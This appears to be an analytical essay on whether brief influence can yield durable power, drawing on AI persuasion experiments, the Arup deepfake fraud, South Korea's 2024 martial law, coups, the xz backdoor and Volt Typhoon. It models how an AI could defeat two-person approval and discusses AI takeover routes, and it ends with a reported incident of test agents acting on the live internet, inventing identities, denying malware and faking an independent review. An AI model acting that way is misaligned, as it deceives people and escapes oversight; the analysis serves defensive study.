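Nearly all of this research measures people's stated opinions, which is a weakness if the aim is to find out what an AI system could get people to do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions among 14,779 British adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign a real petition with their name and email address. Talking with an AI about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject.

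The models and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, though with so few data points a modest link is still possible. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a method that combined all the strategies.

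The explanation may lie in who responded. Opinions moved mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, but signatures came mostly from existing supporters, whom the AI prompted to act. Stubborn opinions therefore offer less protection than they might seem to. An AI system with one evening and a large staff directory might not need to change anyone's mind if it can find an employee who already half agrees.

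The petition and the conversation were both easy settings for persuasion, because participants gave up little by signing and the researchers paid them to be there. The 2025 study also raised doubt about whether people would sit through a long, fact-filled political discussion without being paid. Nobody has run a comparable experiment in which participants could lose their jobs for doing what was asked.

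In the fourth experiment of the study with the debaters, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, competed with 18 canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Roughly four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision.

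By then the persuasion had worn off, as far as anyone could measure. The charity still had the first donation.

### Keeping someone persuaded

An actor can use a conversation in two ways. The first is to get the listener to hold a belief, such as that an AI system deserves more freedom or that a minister should resign. That belief has to last through later conversations with sceptical people and through new reports in the news. If it fades as political opinions do, the actor has to come back and argue again, which a brief window doesn't allow. Repeated conversations might maintain the effect or even strengthen it, but Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the things that nobody has yet tested.

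The actor may instead want the listener to do something once, such as make a payment, release a file or hold a door open for a minute. The persuasion then only has to last until the act is complete, because the listener's second thoughts won't undo it. Persuasion that wears off within a month is enough for this, and so is a lie that will be discovered the next day.

Many decisions fall between the two. A voter persuaded the night before an election needs to stay persuaded for only about twelve hours, and the result then stands for years. But one vote seldom decides an election, so the actor has to reach thousands of people at the right moment and get them to listen. An AI system could hold all those conversations at once, which no canvasser can do, but people might not take part, for the reasons the 2025 study gives.

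Other cases need several people to keep cooperating. Soldiers and officials have to keep obeying orders every day, and strangers pressuring a lone software maintainer may have to continue for months. Persuading one person is most useful to an actor when that person can complete the act alone and immediately, with permanent effect.

### The Arup fraud

In early 2024 criminals found such a person at Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee in the Hong Kong office received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people.

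The call removed the employee's doubts, and the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud on checking with head office. Hong Kong police described the case that February without naming the firm, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. There appears to be no public report that any of the money was recovered.

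The criminals gained a great deal of money but no hold over Arup, which said that its systems were intact and its business unaffected. To keep the money, they had to move it out of the five accounts before a bank or the police could freeze them. This follow-through was brief and well practised. A check with people close at hand exposed the fraud immediately, but nobody made it until after the transfers.

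Briefly deceiving one employee led to a lasting transfer of money. This is not durable power, but an AI system could spend such a sum on computing power or on people.

The Arup case is weaker evidence about persuasion itself than the experiments are. Participants in the experiments talked to strangers who had to win by argument. The criminals who defrauded Arup impersonated people the employee already trusted and was used to obeying, so they didn't need exceptional skill at argument. AI supplied the faces and voices, and as far as is known, humans planned the fraud and gave the orders. The case shows how much an impostor can get from one convincing call, but not whether an AI system could have devised the scheme.

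### Two approvers, a delay and a phone call

Organisations have long dealt with persuasive crooks, usually by requiring more than one person's agreement. With two-person approval, one employee prepares a payment and another has to release it. Suppose an impostor has a 30% chance of persuading each of them. If the two decide independently, the chance of persuading both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

It is hard to make the two approvals independent. If each approver has a chance *p* of giving in, and *r* is the correlation between their decisions, the chance that both give in is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 30%, a correlation of 0.5 raises that chance from 9% to nearly 20%. If the second person simply trusts the first, the correlation is 1 and the chance is 30%, the same as with one approver. A second approver at Arup who had joined the same video call might have added very little protection.

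It also matters who picks the second approver. Imagine that 20 employees can approve payments and that an AI system has a 5% chance of persuading each of them. If one approval is enough, the system has a 64% chance of getting it. If it needs approval from any two employees, the chance is 26%. If the second approval has to come from one particular person, whom the first approver can't choose, the chance falls to about 3%.

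These figures assume that people who refuse don't report the attempt. Suppose the AI system approaches employees one after another, and half of those who refuse report it at once. Its chance of persuading at least one person before the first report then falls from 64% to about 10%. A system that can talk to all 20 in the same minute avoids much of this drop, because it has their answers before the first report reaches anyone. Organisations could counter that by waiting a few hours before acting on any approval.

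A delay is useful because it gives people time to ask somebody else or look at the evidence, which is what the commenter on the AI-box game had in mind. It also allows a report from one employee to stop a payment that another has approved. A night's sleep alone probably won't do much to weaken the persuasion, since a good part of the effect in the political experiments was still there after a month.

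Slowing down the conversation helps a little. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to about 50 words a message and a minute and a half between messages, the systems lost their advantage over coached debaters. They were still about as persuasive as those debaters, who were the most persuasive people in the study.

People also can't rely on a feeling that something is wrong. In the same study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied. A second approver who reads the conversation and judges whether it sounds right may therefore repeat the first one's mistake. Approvers do better to ignore the conversation and confirm the request through a channel the other party doesn't control.

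In a call-back, the employee hangs up and rings the supposed sender on a number from the company's own records. Being able to fake someone's face on a video call doesn't help an impostor answer that person's phone. At Arup, a check with head office exposed the fraud, and would have prevented it if made before the first transfer.

Call-backs fail when the number comes from the suspicious message itself, or when the impostor has already broken into the phone or email system. They also fail when employees are afraid to bother a senior manager who has stressed that the matter is secret and urgent, so a good rule makes the call mandatory. Two-person approval can fail because a very small office may have no second person, and in a busy one the second person may release a hundred payments a day without reading them. A rule that applies only above a certain amount can miss a series of smaller transfers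 unless somebody watches the total. The payments at Arup averaged about HK$13 million each.

A newer problem arises when both approvers ask the same AI assistant whether a request looks genuine. Their approvals then rest on a single opinion, and adding more approvers who ask the same assistant doesn't change that. This is a small version of Christiano's worry about defenders who depend on AI systems that may not be on their side. The assistant could influence the decision without arguing for anything, just by leaving one awkward fact out of a summary.

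An impostor can also target the approval rule itself. If one administrator can switch off the second approval or add a new approver, the impostor only needs to persuade that administrator. Changes to the rule therefore need the same two signatures and the same delay as the payments it protects. The rule also doesn't cover acts that one employee can carry out alone, such as sending a confidential file to an outside address.

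## Seizing the centre of a state

Coups are a good test of the claim that lasting power needs many people's cooperation, because the first success often takes a single night and historians can see who obeyed the next day. A ruler who wants to govern by force needs thousands of people to do as he says, starting with the soldiers at the door of parliament, whereas persuading one employee may be enough to empty a company's bank account.

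### Six hours in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television on 3 December 2024. *South Korea's Impeachment Tests* (Kwak Nohyun, 2025) gives the time as 10:29 p.m. His decree banned the activities of the National Assembly, local assemblies and political parties. This was a self-coup, in which a leader already in office takes powers the constitution denies him.

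Yoon had advantages that most plotters lack. He commanded the armed forces, could go on television whenever he liked, and had prepared for months. According to the indictment of his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, Yoon had met Kim and others about ten times since March to discuss martial law. An earlier defence minister had opposed the idea, and Yoon had moved him to another post and given Kim the job.

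The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the assembly's 300 members demand it. So Yoon needed the army to close the chamber before 151 members could get inside and vote.

The Constitutional Court later established much of what happened next in a verdict translated as *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*. Yoon called the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade of the assembly. Some members climbed over the wall, but others never got in. Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to enter the main building. Other troops went to the National Election Commission, where they took the duty staff's phones and filmed the computer systems. The head of military counterintelligence tried to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker of the assembly and the party leaders.

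At about one in the morning, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. An officer who overheard Yoon's phone calls that night testified that the president wanted troops to keep trying to enter the building even if the motion passed, and that he said he could declare martial law two or three more times (Asia News Network, *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*). If the officer is right, the vote alone didn't end Yoon's attempt. Yoon and his cabinet lifted martial law at about 4:30, six hours after it began.

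### Who did not obey

The most important order was to remove the lawmakers. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon told the head of the Army Special Warfare Command, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, and others to break down the doors and drag everyone out. Kwak said three days later that he had defied such an order because it was "clearly illegal", according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). He at first attributed the order to the defence minister, but soon told the assembly that the president had called him directly. He repeated this in February 2025, according to The Korea Times (2025), although Yoon's lawyers denied it.

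General Kwak's testimony makes the refusal look like a joint decision. In The Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*, he describes asking his field commanders whether to fire warning shots or cut off the electricity, and they said no. The commander of the 707th Special Mission Group, a special forces unit, warned that pushing further would be dangerous, and General Kwak told him not to proceed.

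One of his subordinates, a brigade commander, gave a different account. He testified that General Kwak had passed on the president's order to break down the door, and to cut the power if necessary, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. Both accounts could be true if Kwak first relayed the order and then dropped it when his officers objected.

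A second group of soldiers, from the Capital Defense Command, waited at Seogang Bridge, on the way to the assembly. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* presents their colonel, Cho Seong-hyun, as one of the hidden heroes of the night because he told them not to cross. In August 2026 a special prosecutor charged him with taking part in the insurrection. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, the prosecutor's team argues that he was not refusing orders. Herald Business describes evidence that he told the waiting units to leave their guns in the vehicles and take batons. The charge has not been proven in court, but it is a good reason not to rely much on the heroic account.

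It may not matter much whether any of these officers was a hero. The Constitutional Court credited the assembly's quick vote to the resistance of citizens and to the "passive performance of duties by the military and police". Dragging 190 people past a crowd takes hard work by many soldiers, so it was enough for them to be slow, and nobody had to mutiny. The raid on the election commission, which needed fewer people and met no crowd, went ahead as ordered.

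Kim Yong-hyun had seen the difficulty himself. At his confirmation hearing in September, he dismissed talk of martial law as out of date and asked lawmakers whether they thought the military would even follow such an order.

Yoon may have failed only because his troops arrived after the lawmakers. If the troops had arrived first, they could have locked an empty building, and many soldiers who wouldn't drag a politician out would probably guard a door. So the case doesn't show that the plan was bound to fail. But even if the troops had locked the building, Yoon would have needed the same soldiers to keep the assembly shut. The judge who later sentenced him found that he had meant to paralyse it "for a considerable period", according to Arab News' *Former South Korea leader Yoon Suk Yeol gets life in prison*. Reluctant soldiers might have become less useful with each week of protests.

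### The checks that came afterwards

Yoon was still president on the morning of 4 December, and the first attempt to remove him failed. Most of his party stayed away from the impeachment vote on 7 December, so only 195 members were present for a motion that needed 200 votes. A week later, impeachment passed by 204 votes to 85. Twelve of the 204 came from Yoon's own party, according to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment*, so it would have failed if five of them had voted against it.

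The remaining checks took longer, but their outcomes were less close. Yoon used his security guards to resist arrest for a time, but investigators took him into custody in January 2025. The Constitutional Court heard 16 witnesses and removed him on 4 April, 111 days after it received the case, as the judge Eungi Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. Removal needed six votes, and all eight sitting justices voted for it. Yoon's rival Lee Jae Myung won the election that followed in June.

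Courts are still dealing with the criminal cases. A district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026, and an appeal court will rule on the case on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). Another sentence became final in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld seven years for bypassing his cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation and resisting arrest, according to Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). In December an appeal court cut a third sentence from 30 years to 23, in a case about drones that Yoon allegedly sent over Pyongyang to create a pretext, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

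The people who had carried out his orders were punished too. The district court sentenced Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years in prison, the national police chief to 12 and the head of the assembly's security guard to three, according to the legal site Just Security. It acquitted two other men because the evidence didn't show that they knew and shared the plan's purpose.

The prospect of such trials can influence a coup while it is under way. An officer who expects the courts to be working the following year has a strong reason to be slow in carrying out a plotter's orders. Korean officers had a precedent, because a court had convicted the former military ruler Chun Doo-hwan in 1996. A verification bottleneck that takes effect only months later can therefore weaken a plotter's hold in the first hour, if people expect it to take effect.

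### Half of coups succeed, for at least a week

Yoon's attempt would not count in the best-known dataset of coups because he was the sitting executive. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) and its later updates include only illegal and overt attempts by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. They count an attempt as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

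By that standard, about half of coup attempts succeed. *Coups and regimes*, which uses a recent version of the data, counts 491 attempts since 1950 and 245 successes, or 49.9%. The share was almost the same in the September 2015 version, *Powell-Thyne coup data*, which lists 236 successes and 238 failures.

That is a high rate for something so dangerous, but it is a poor guide to what would happen to a plotter picked at random. The data leave out plots that never became overt attempts, and people who don't like their odds usually don't try. The rate also varies widely between countries. Nine of 13 attempts succeeded in Haiti, while all 13 failed in Venezuela. If each Venezuelan attempt had had an even chance of success, all 13 would have failed only about once in 8,000 times.

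Even the number of coups depends on the definition. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* compares the 245 successful coups with Archigos, a dataset of political leaders that lists about 145 irregular exits from office between 1945 and 2015, a little more than half of them coups.

Holding power for seven days is enough to distinguish a coup from a riot, but it is far short of durable power. The number of coups shows only indirectly how long the winners last. Bolivia had 11 successful coups in about 75 years, or one every seven years on average. Since coups tend to come in clusters, the gaps during its worst decades must have been much shorter. Where coups are that common, many of the rulers they overthrow probably came to power the same way. A coup may also leave the regime in place and replace only the general at the top, so the officers keep power as a group.

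Chun Doo-hwan did much better. On the night of 12 December 1979, weeks after the assassination of President Park Chung-hee, Chun and his allies arrested the army's chief of staff and took control of the army. He needed months of further action and a good deal of killing to secure the power he had gained that night. In May 1980 he extended martial law to the whole country, and troops killed large numbers of protesters in the city of Gwangju. He ruled until 1988. He also had Hanahoe, a secret society of officers that he had helped build over many years. Yoon's circle included several graduates of his old high school, but most had attended in different years and hadn't known him there.

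### Backing the side that will win

The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why one night can sometimes be enough to seize power by treating a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do. His book *Seizing power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and his own list of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, officers on the ground can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

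Suppose an officer can't change the result of a coup by himself and only wants to avoid being on the losing side. His penalty is *A* if he resists a coup that succeeds and *B* if he joins one that fails. If *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, he should join when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*). If the penalties are equal, he joins once he thinks success is more likely than failure. If the penalty for joining a failed coup is four times the penalty for resisting a successful one, he waits until he thinks the chance of success is above 80%.

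But *p* depends on what the officers believe. If they all put the coup's chances at 30%, they stay loyal and it fails. If they all put its chances at 90%, they join and it succeeds, even though the army, its weapons and its opinion of the government are the same.

Plotters try to seize the radio station because a broadcast reaches every commander at once, and each knows that the others were listening. If the plotters telephoned 20 commanders one by one, each would wonder what the others had heard. A broadcast also shows that the government couldn't protect its own transmitter. A general at the top of the army may not need a broadcast, because he can call the other generals to a meeting, but a captain can't.

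Singh's account is the strongest historical argument that a brief window can be enough to gain lasting power. Controlling a broadcasting studio for an hour may decide who commands an army for years, and the result tends to sustain itself because no commander wants to be the first to change sides again. The new ruler still depends on the cooperation of thousands of people, but he doesn't have to win them over one at a time.

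Seizing the centre of a state works when most officers are undecided, the claim of victory is believable, and nobody can broadcast a convincing answer. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow controlled Soviet state television, but the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin denouncing them from on top of a tank, and the coup collapsed within three days. President Yoon of South Korea had television and the legal right to command, but everyone knew to watch the legislature for a rival signal. When 190 lawmakers from both sides of politics voted unanimously against him, each officer learned that the president was probably going to lose, and that other officers knew it too.

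An AI system that controlled a country's broadcasters for an hour could fake an announcement of this kind. A denial the next morning might come too late if enough units had already moved. But commanders have their own channels and can telephone a general to ask whether he really said it. They also need somebody to side with, and officers who have long experience of guessing which general will win have no experience of obeying a computer program that claims to have won. A person using the AI system, or a figurehead it chose, would fit Singh's account much better than the system acting in its own name.

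### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo uses much older cases to argue that a small force can take lasting control of a large society. In *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he answers people who think an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec empire and Francisco Pizarro the Inca empire, each starting with a few hundred men. Afonso de Albuquerque captured important trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal at about the same time. Kokotajlo thinks better technology and strategic skill probably explain these conquests. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read more history and his overall opinion hadn't changed.

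Cortés's own figures show how much he depended on other people. By the final assault on Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up at most about 1.2% of his army. The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a city whose people had already been thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs.

Cortés's first attempt to control Tenochtitlán was closer to a brief window of influence, and it failed. He entered the city as a guest in November 1519 and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage, which gave him great influence there for some months. Holding Moctezuma was not enough once the people stopped obeying their emperor, and in the summer of 1520 they drove Cortés out with heavy losses. He took the city the following year, after gathering allies, building boats and laying siege to it.

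Disease also helped Cortés. Smallpox spread through central Mexico between the retreat and the siege, killing many commanders as well as ordinary soldiers. Kokotajlo replies that disease can't be the main explanation, because it gave Afonso no such help. That is a fair point, but Afonso, who had no epidemic to help him, also gained much less, taking ports rather than empires.

Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor Atahualpa is the nearest example of winning an empire in an afternoon. He ambushed Atahualpa at Cajamarca in November 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Incas had just fought a civil war, and an epidemic that arrived ahead of the Spaniards had probably helped to cause it. Orders in the empire came from the top, so Pizarro could use his captive's authority for a while. But a large rebel army besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco in 1536, and Spanish rivals murdered Pizarro in 1541. An independent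 Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572, forty years after the ambush.

Spain kept Peru for almost three centuries, so the ambush contributed to lasting power. Pizarro himself held power for less than nine years, and most of the lasting power went to the Spanish crown, which could keep sending ships, soldiers and officials.

Kokotajlo is still right that a small force doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else put together if the others are divided and it can tip the balance between them. The Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat an old enemy, not to bring about Spanish rule. They probably thought they were using Cortés, until the Spanish broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. This is a problem for people who are reassured that an AI system would need others' cooperation, because it might likewise get a great deal of help from companies, parties or governments that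 each wanted an advantage over a rival and never intended to hand over control.

### If machines replace the soldiers

Everything described so far depends on people who can refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this obstacle if it surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They point out that even dictators today have to rely on soldiers and civil servants, but a ruler with an AI workforce might not. The plotter in their account is human, most likely the head of a leading AI project, a head of state or a military official.

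They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could staff the army or the civil service with AI systems that are loyal only to him. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the state, and those loyalties might be hard to detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at the skills a coup requires.

Replacing officers with AI changes the chance that an order to clear a parliament is carried out. If the order passes through five officers, and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying, all five obey only about 33% of the time. If copies of one AI model do all five jobs, they will probably all make the same choice, and the chance that all five obey rises to about 80%. The same correlation could protect the parliament. If the developer has trained the model to refuse such an order 99 times in 100, all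 five copies will probably refuse together. The outcome then depends heavily on how the developer trained one model, and on whether anyone has tampered with it since.

No country yet has an army that could clear a parliament without human soldiers. Building one would take years of budgets and contracts, which legislators and rival officers could see and block. So Davidson and colleagues' argument suggests that a long period of handing jobs to machines could make a brief window decisive later, not that a brief window is enough today. This is close to Kokotajlo's idea of a point of no return.

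AI may change the office work of a coup sooner than it changes the soldiering. On the night of martial law, the counterintelligence chief had to ask the deputy head of the national spy agency to help find the 14 people on his list. A senior official who doesn't like such a request can stall, ask questions or tell somebody. An AI system with access to phone locations could find them in seconds, and perhaps nobody outside the plot would know about the request.

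A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotter would have to trust the AI systems to take power and then give it to him. He couldn't easily have people watch the systems, because the point of using AI is to do without those people. An attempted coup might therefore make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. This risk could deter a careful plotter, but an ambitious one may well decide that his own systems are reliable. Everyone else would lose control whether the plotter or the systems took power.

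Barak and Edelman's point about defenders having their own AI is a strong answer if legislators, courts and loyal officers all have access to it, but a weak one if access is exclusive, as Davidson and colleagues fear. A state also has to keep its power stations, ports and hospitals running. Even a ruler with a perfectly obedient army would face a general strike unless AI had taken over much of that work. Workers would have this leverage in the first years of automation and lose it gradually, with no clear date when it ended.

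## Hidden access to software and infrastructure

Unlike a coup, which needs thousands of people to obey, an intrusion into a computer network only has to go unnoticed. A secret way into a system might then stay open for years while the person who made it does nothing, so hidden access is a good test of the claim that one short act can secure a lasting gain. Three human operations sought this kind of access, with very different results.

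### Two years of preparation, five weeks of access

xz is a free program for compressing files, and many versions of the Linux operating system include it. For years a volunteer, Lasse Collin, looked after it. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, harmless improvements. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what followed from public emails and the project's own records.

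In April 2022, someone using the name Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was slow to accept Jia Tan's work, and a Dennis Ens soon joined in. They urged Collin to hand xz to someone else. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems, that xz was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. The complainers' email addresses seem to appear nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented both people. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release of xz.

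The attacker waited almost another year before adding a backdoor, hidden code that would have let them run any command on an affected machine without logging in. The first release with the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024, 848 days after Jia Tan's first message.

The attacker kept working after releasing the backdoor. Users reported crashes, and an error-checking tool began to flag the part of xz that contained the backdoor. For unrelated reasons, another developer changed a different Linux component in a way that would apparently have defeated the attack once the change reached users. On 9 March the attacker published a repaired version of xz with a misleading explanation. Later that month Jia Tan and another apparently invented person asked Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux, to adopt it. The backdoor was not a self-sustaining action, because other people kept changing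 the software around it. If the attacker had left in February, it would probably have stopped working or been discovered.

Andres Freund, an engineer, discovered the xz backdoor after noticing that logins to some Debian test systems were using a lot of processing power. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and warned Debian privately on 28 March. Debian went back to an older version the same day, and Freund warned the public the next day. The backdoor had been available for 33 days, and the Linux versions that had adopted it were mostly pre-release.

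The discovery owed a lot to luck. Freund wrote that he was not a security researcher, and no formal review had caught what he found. If the backdoor had run half a second faster, it might have reached the stable versions of Linux that companies run on their servers. But the attacker needed luck too. The crashes, the error reports and the other developer's tidying could each have ended the attack, and the program had so many users that people outside the project had many chances to notice something odd.

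### Five years inside infrastructure networks

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that US agencies say works for the Chinese state. In a February 2024 advisory, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners reported signs that the group had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years (CISA, 2024). According to Axios' *China had "persistent" access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (2024), the targets included water, transport, energy and communications systems, and the group relied heavily on stolen administrator passwords. An intruder who logs in with a real employee's password is hard to tell apart from that employee.

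If an intruder faced a steady 1% risk of discovery each week, only about 7% of footholds would last five years (about 260 weeks). For an even chance of lasting that long, the weekly risk would have to be about 0.27%. But the agencies said "some" networks, and these may be the best-hidden few out of a much larger number, most of which operators cleaned up early. The finding is therefore good evidence that a foothold can last five years, but weak evidence of how often that happens.

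The same advisory, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre as *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, describes how the group studied each target carefully beforehand and then devoted "ongoing resources" to keeping its access and understanding the network. Unlike a state, an actor with only one night of access can't pay people to do this work for years.

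Most public information about the removal concerns the tools the group used to hide. OODA Loop, a security news site, notes that the Justice Department had acted against Volt Typhoon the week before the advisory. The target was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, which the group used to hide where its attacks came from, according to Red Sky Alliance's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors of Compromise*. Taking down the botnet made the group easier to see, but it didn't remove the group's footholds inside each water company or port. The agencies urged the operators to hunt for those themselves.

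That kind of clean-up is hard to confirm, because an operator that searches and finds nothing may still have a well-hidden intruder. The xz backdoor was easier to check for, since anyone could check which version a computer was running.

It is also unclear how much the group gained. OODA Loop reports that the activity discovered by early 2024 was spying, although CISA thought the group was probably preparing to disrupt services in a future conflict. The five-year finding concerned IT networks, the ordinary computer systems of these organisations, and access to a utility's email does not by itself give control of its pumps.

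### A worm that its makers could not command

Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, copied itself from computer to computer and infected millions of them. It switched off Windows updates and antivirus protection, which left those computers open to other malicious software. Its makers could have used the infected machines as a botnet.

About two dozen companies, together with universities and institutes, formed the Conficker Working Group to stop the makers of the Conficker worm. Infected computers looked for instructions at a changing list of internet addresses, so the group worked with the organisations that manage those addresses to prevent the makers from gaining control of them. *Conficker Summary and Review*, a presentation by ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, gives a chronology of these events. In early 2009 the makers produced a version that tried more addresses and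 could also pass data directly between infected machines. In April another version became active on computers that already had the worm. It removed itself from May onwards but left the direct network in place.

The Department of Homeland Security paid for a review of the effort, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) reports that nearly everyone interviewed for the review thought the working group had stopped Conficker's makers from commanding the infected machines. ICANN's chronology suggests that the block was incomplete at first, since the makers could apparently still reach some infected computers in April 2009. But nobody seems to have turned Conficker into the weapon that people feared.

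The Conficker Working Group considered its inability to clean the infected computers its biggest failure, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. Millions of machines still had the worm in January 2011, as Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011) reports. Conficker survived because it had spread faster than people removed it, but this did not make it useful to its makers.

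Conficker could survive without further effort from its makers, but defenders had to keep working to contain it. The working group was still blocking addresses more than two years after the worm appeared and said it would continue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*. If it had stopped, the makers, whom nobody had identified, might have regained control of their botnet. When a defence depends on volunteers and companies staying interested for years, a patient attacker could wait for them to lose interest.

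### Access, use and control

People use "access" to mean at least three things: the intruder's program or password is still there, the intruder can still return and use it, or the intruder can control people's decisions. Durable power needs the third, where people do what the intruder wants, knowingly or not.

In 2011, Conficker was still present on computers, but its makers could apparently no longer use that access. Volt Typhoon kept its access and could use it, at least for spying, but the advisory shows no sign that this had changed anyone's decisions.

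The xz attacker, Jia Tan, came closest to controlling decisions, more through the job of maintainer than through the backdoor. For about a year, Jia Tan decided what went into a program that Linux developers around the world passed on to their users, largely on trust. That authority ended as soon as Freund published his warning, because it depended on people's good opinion of Jia Tan. Conficker didn't need anyone's trust, and it stayed on millions of computers long after it became widely known. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern probably holds elsewhere. Power that depends on trust is worth more than control of an infected computer, but it can be lost much faster because people can simply withdraw their trust.

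An intruder might still gain control over decisions by using a hidden foothold as a threat. For example, a government could threaten to cut off a rival's electricity unless the rival backs down. But the threat only works if the rival believes it, and proving that the foothold exists shows the rival what to look for. The intruder then has to get its way before the operators find and close the foothold, and survive any retaliation. An AI agent with only the foothold would have much less to bargain with than China, which has an army and an economy behind any such threat.

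A short disruption could be enough for a state to gain durable power. If it used hidden access to cause a power failure that delayed an enemy's ships for a week, and took an island in that week, it could hold the island with soldiers long after the electricity returned. The hidden access would have contributed to durable power only because the state already had the means to take and hold the island.

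An intruder could also secretly alter the information that people rely on. An official who acts on false figures does what the intruder wants without knowing it. This would avoid the problem with threats, and it is the form of control that best fits an AI system's skills. None of the three operations is known to have done it on any scale. The false figures would have to agree with everything else the official sees, which gets harder the longer the deception lasts.

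### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026 AI agents attempted something like the xz operation without anyone asking them to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running hacking exercises in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

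In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet, taking 19 actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the people who ran the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. It also sent messages and files to real people in the hope that they or their AI coding tools would run them. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper on his blog and reproduces a chart of the whole sequence, which lasted 34.5 hours. According to the chart, the agent seems to have picked the wrong project, one with no connection to its task.

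A member of the public who suspected the code opened it on an isolated test machine, and the agent briefly gained access to that machine. After someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong, and thanked that account for the check. A human maintainer still refused the code.

AISI found out separately, on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. By then agents had been acting outside the exercise for up to three days. AISI later worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the people it had contacted. AISI has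 found no resulting real-world harm.

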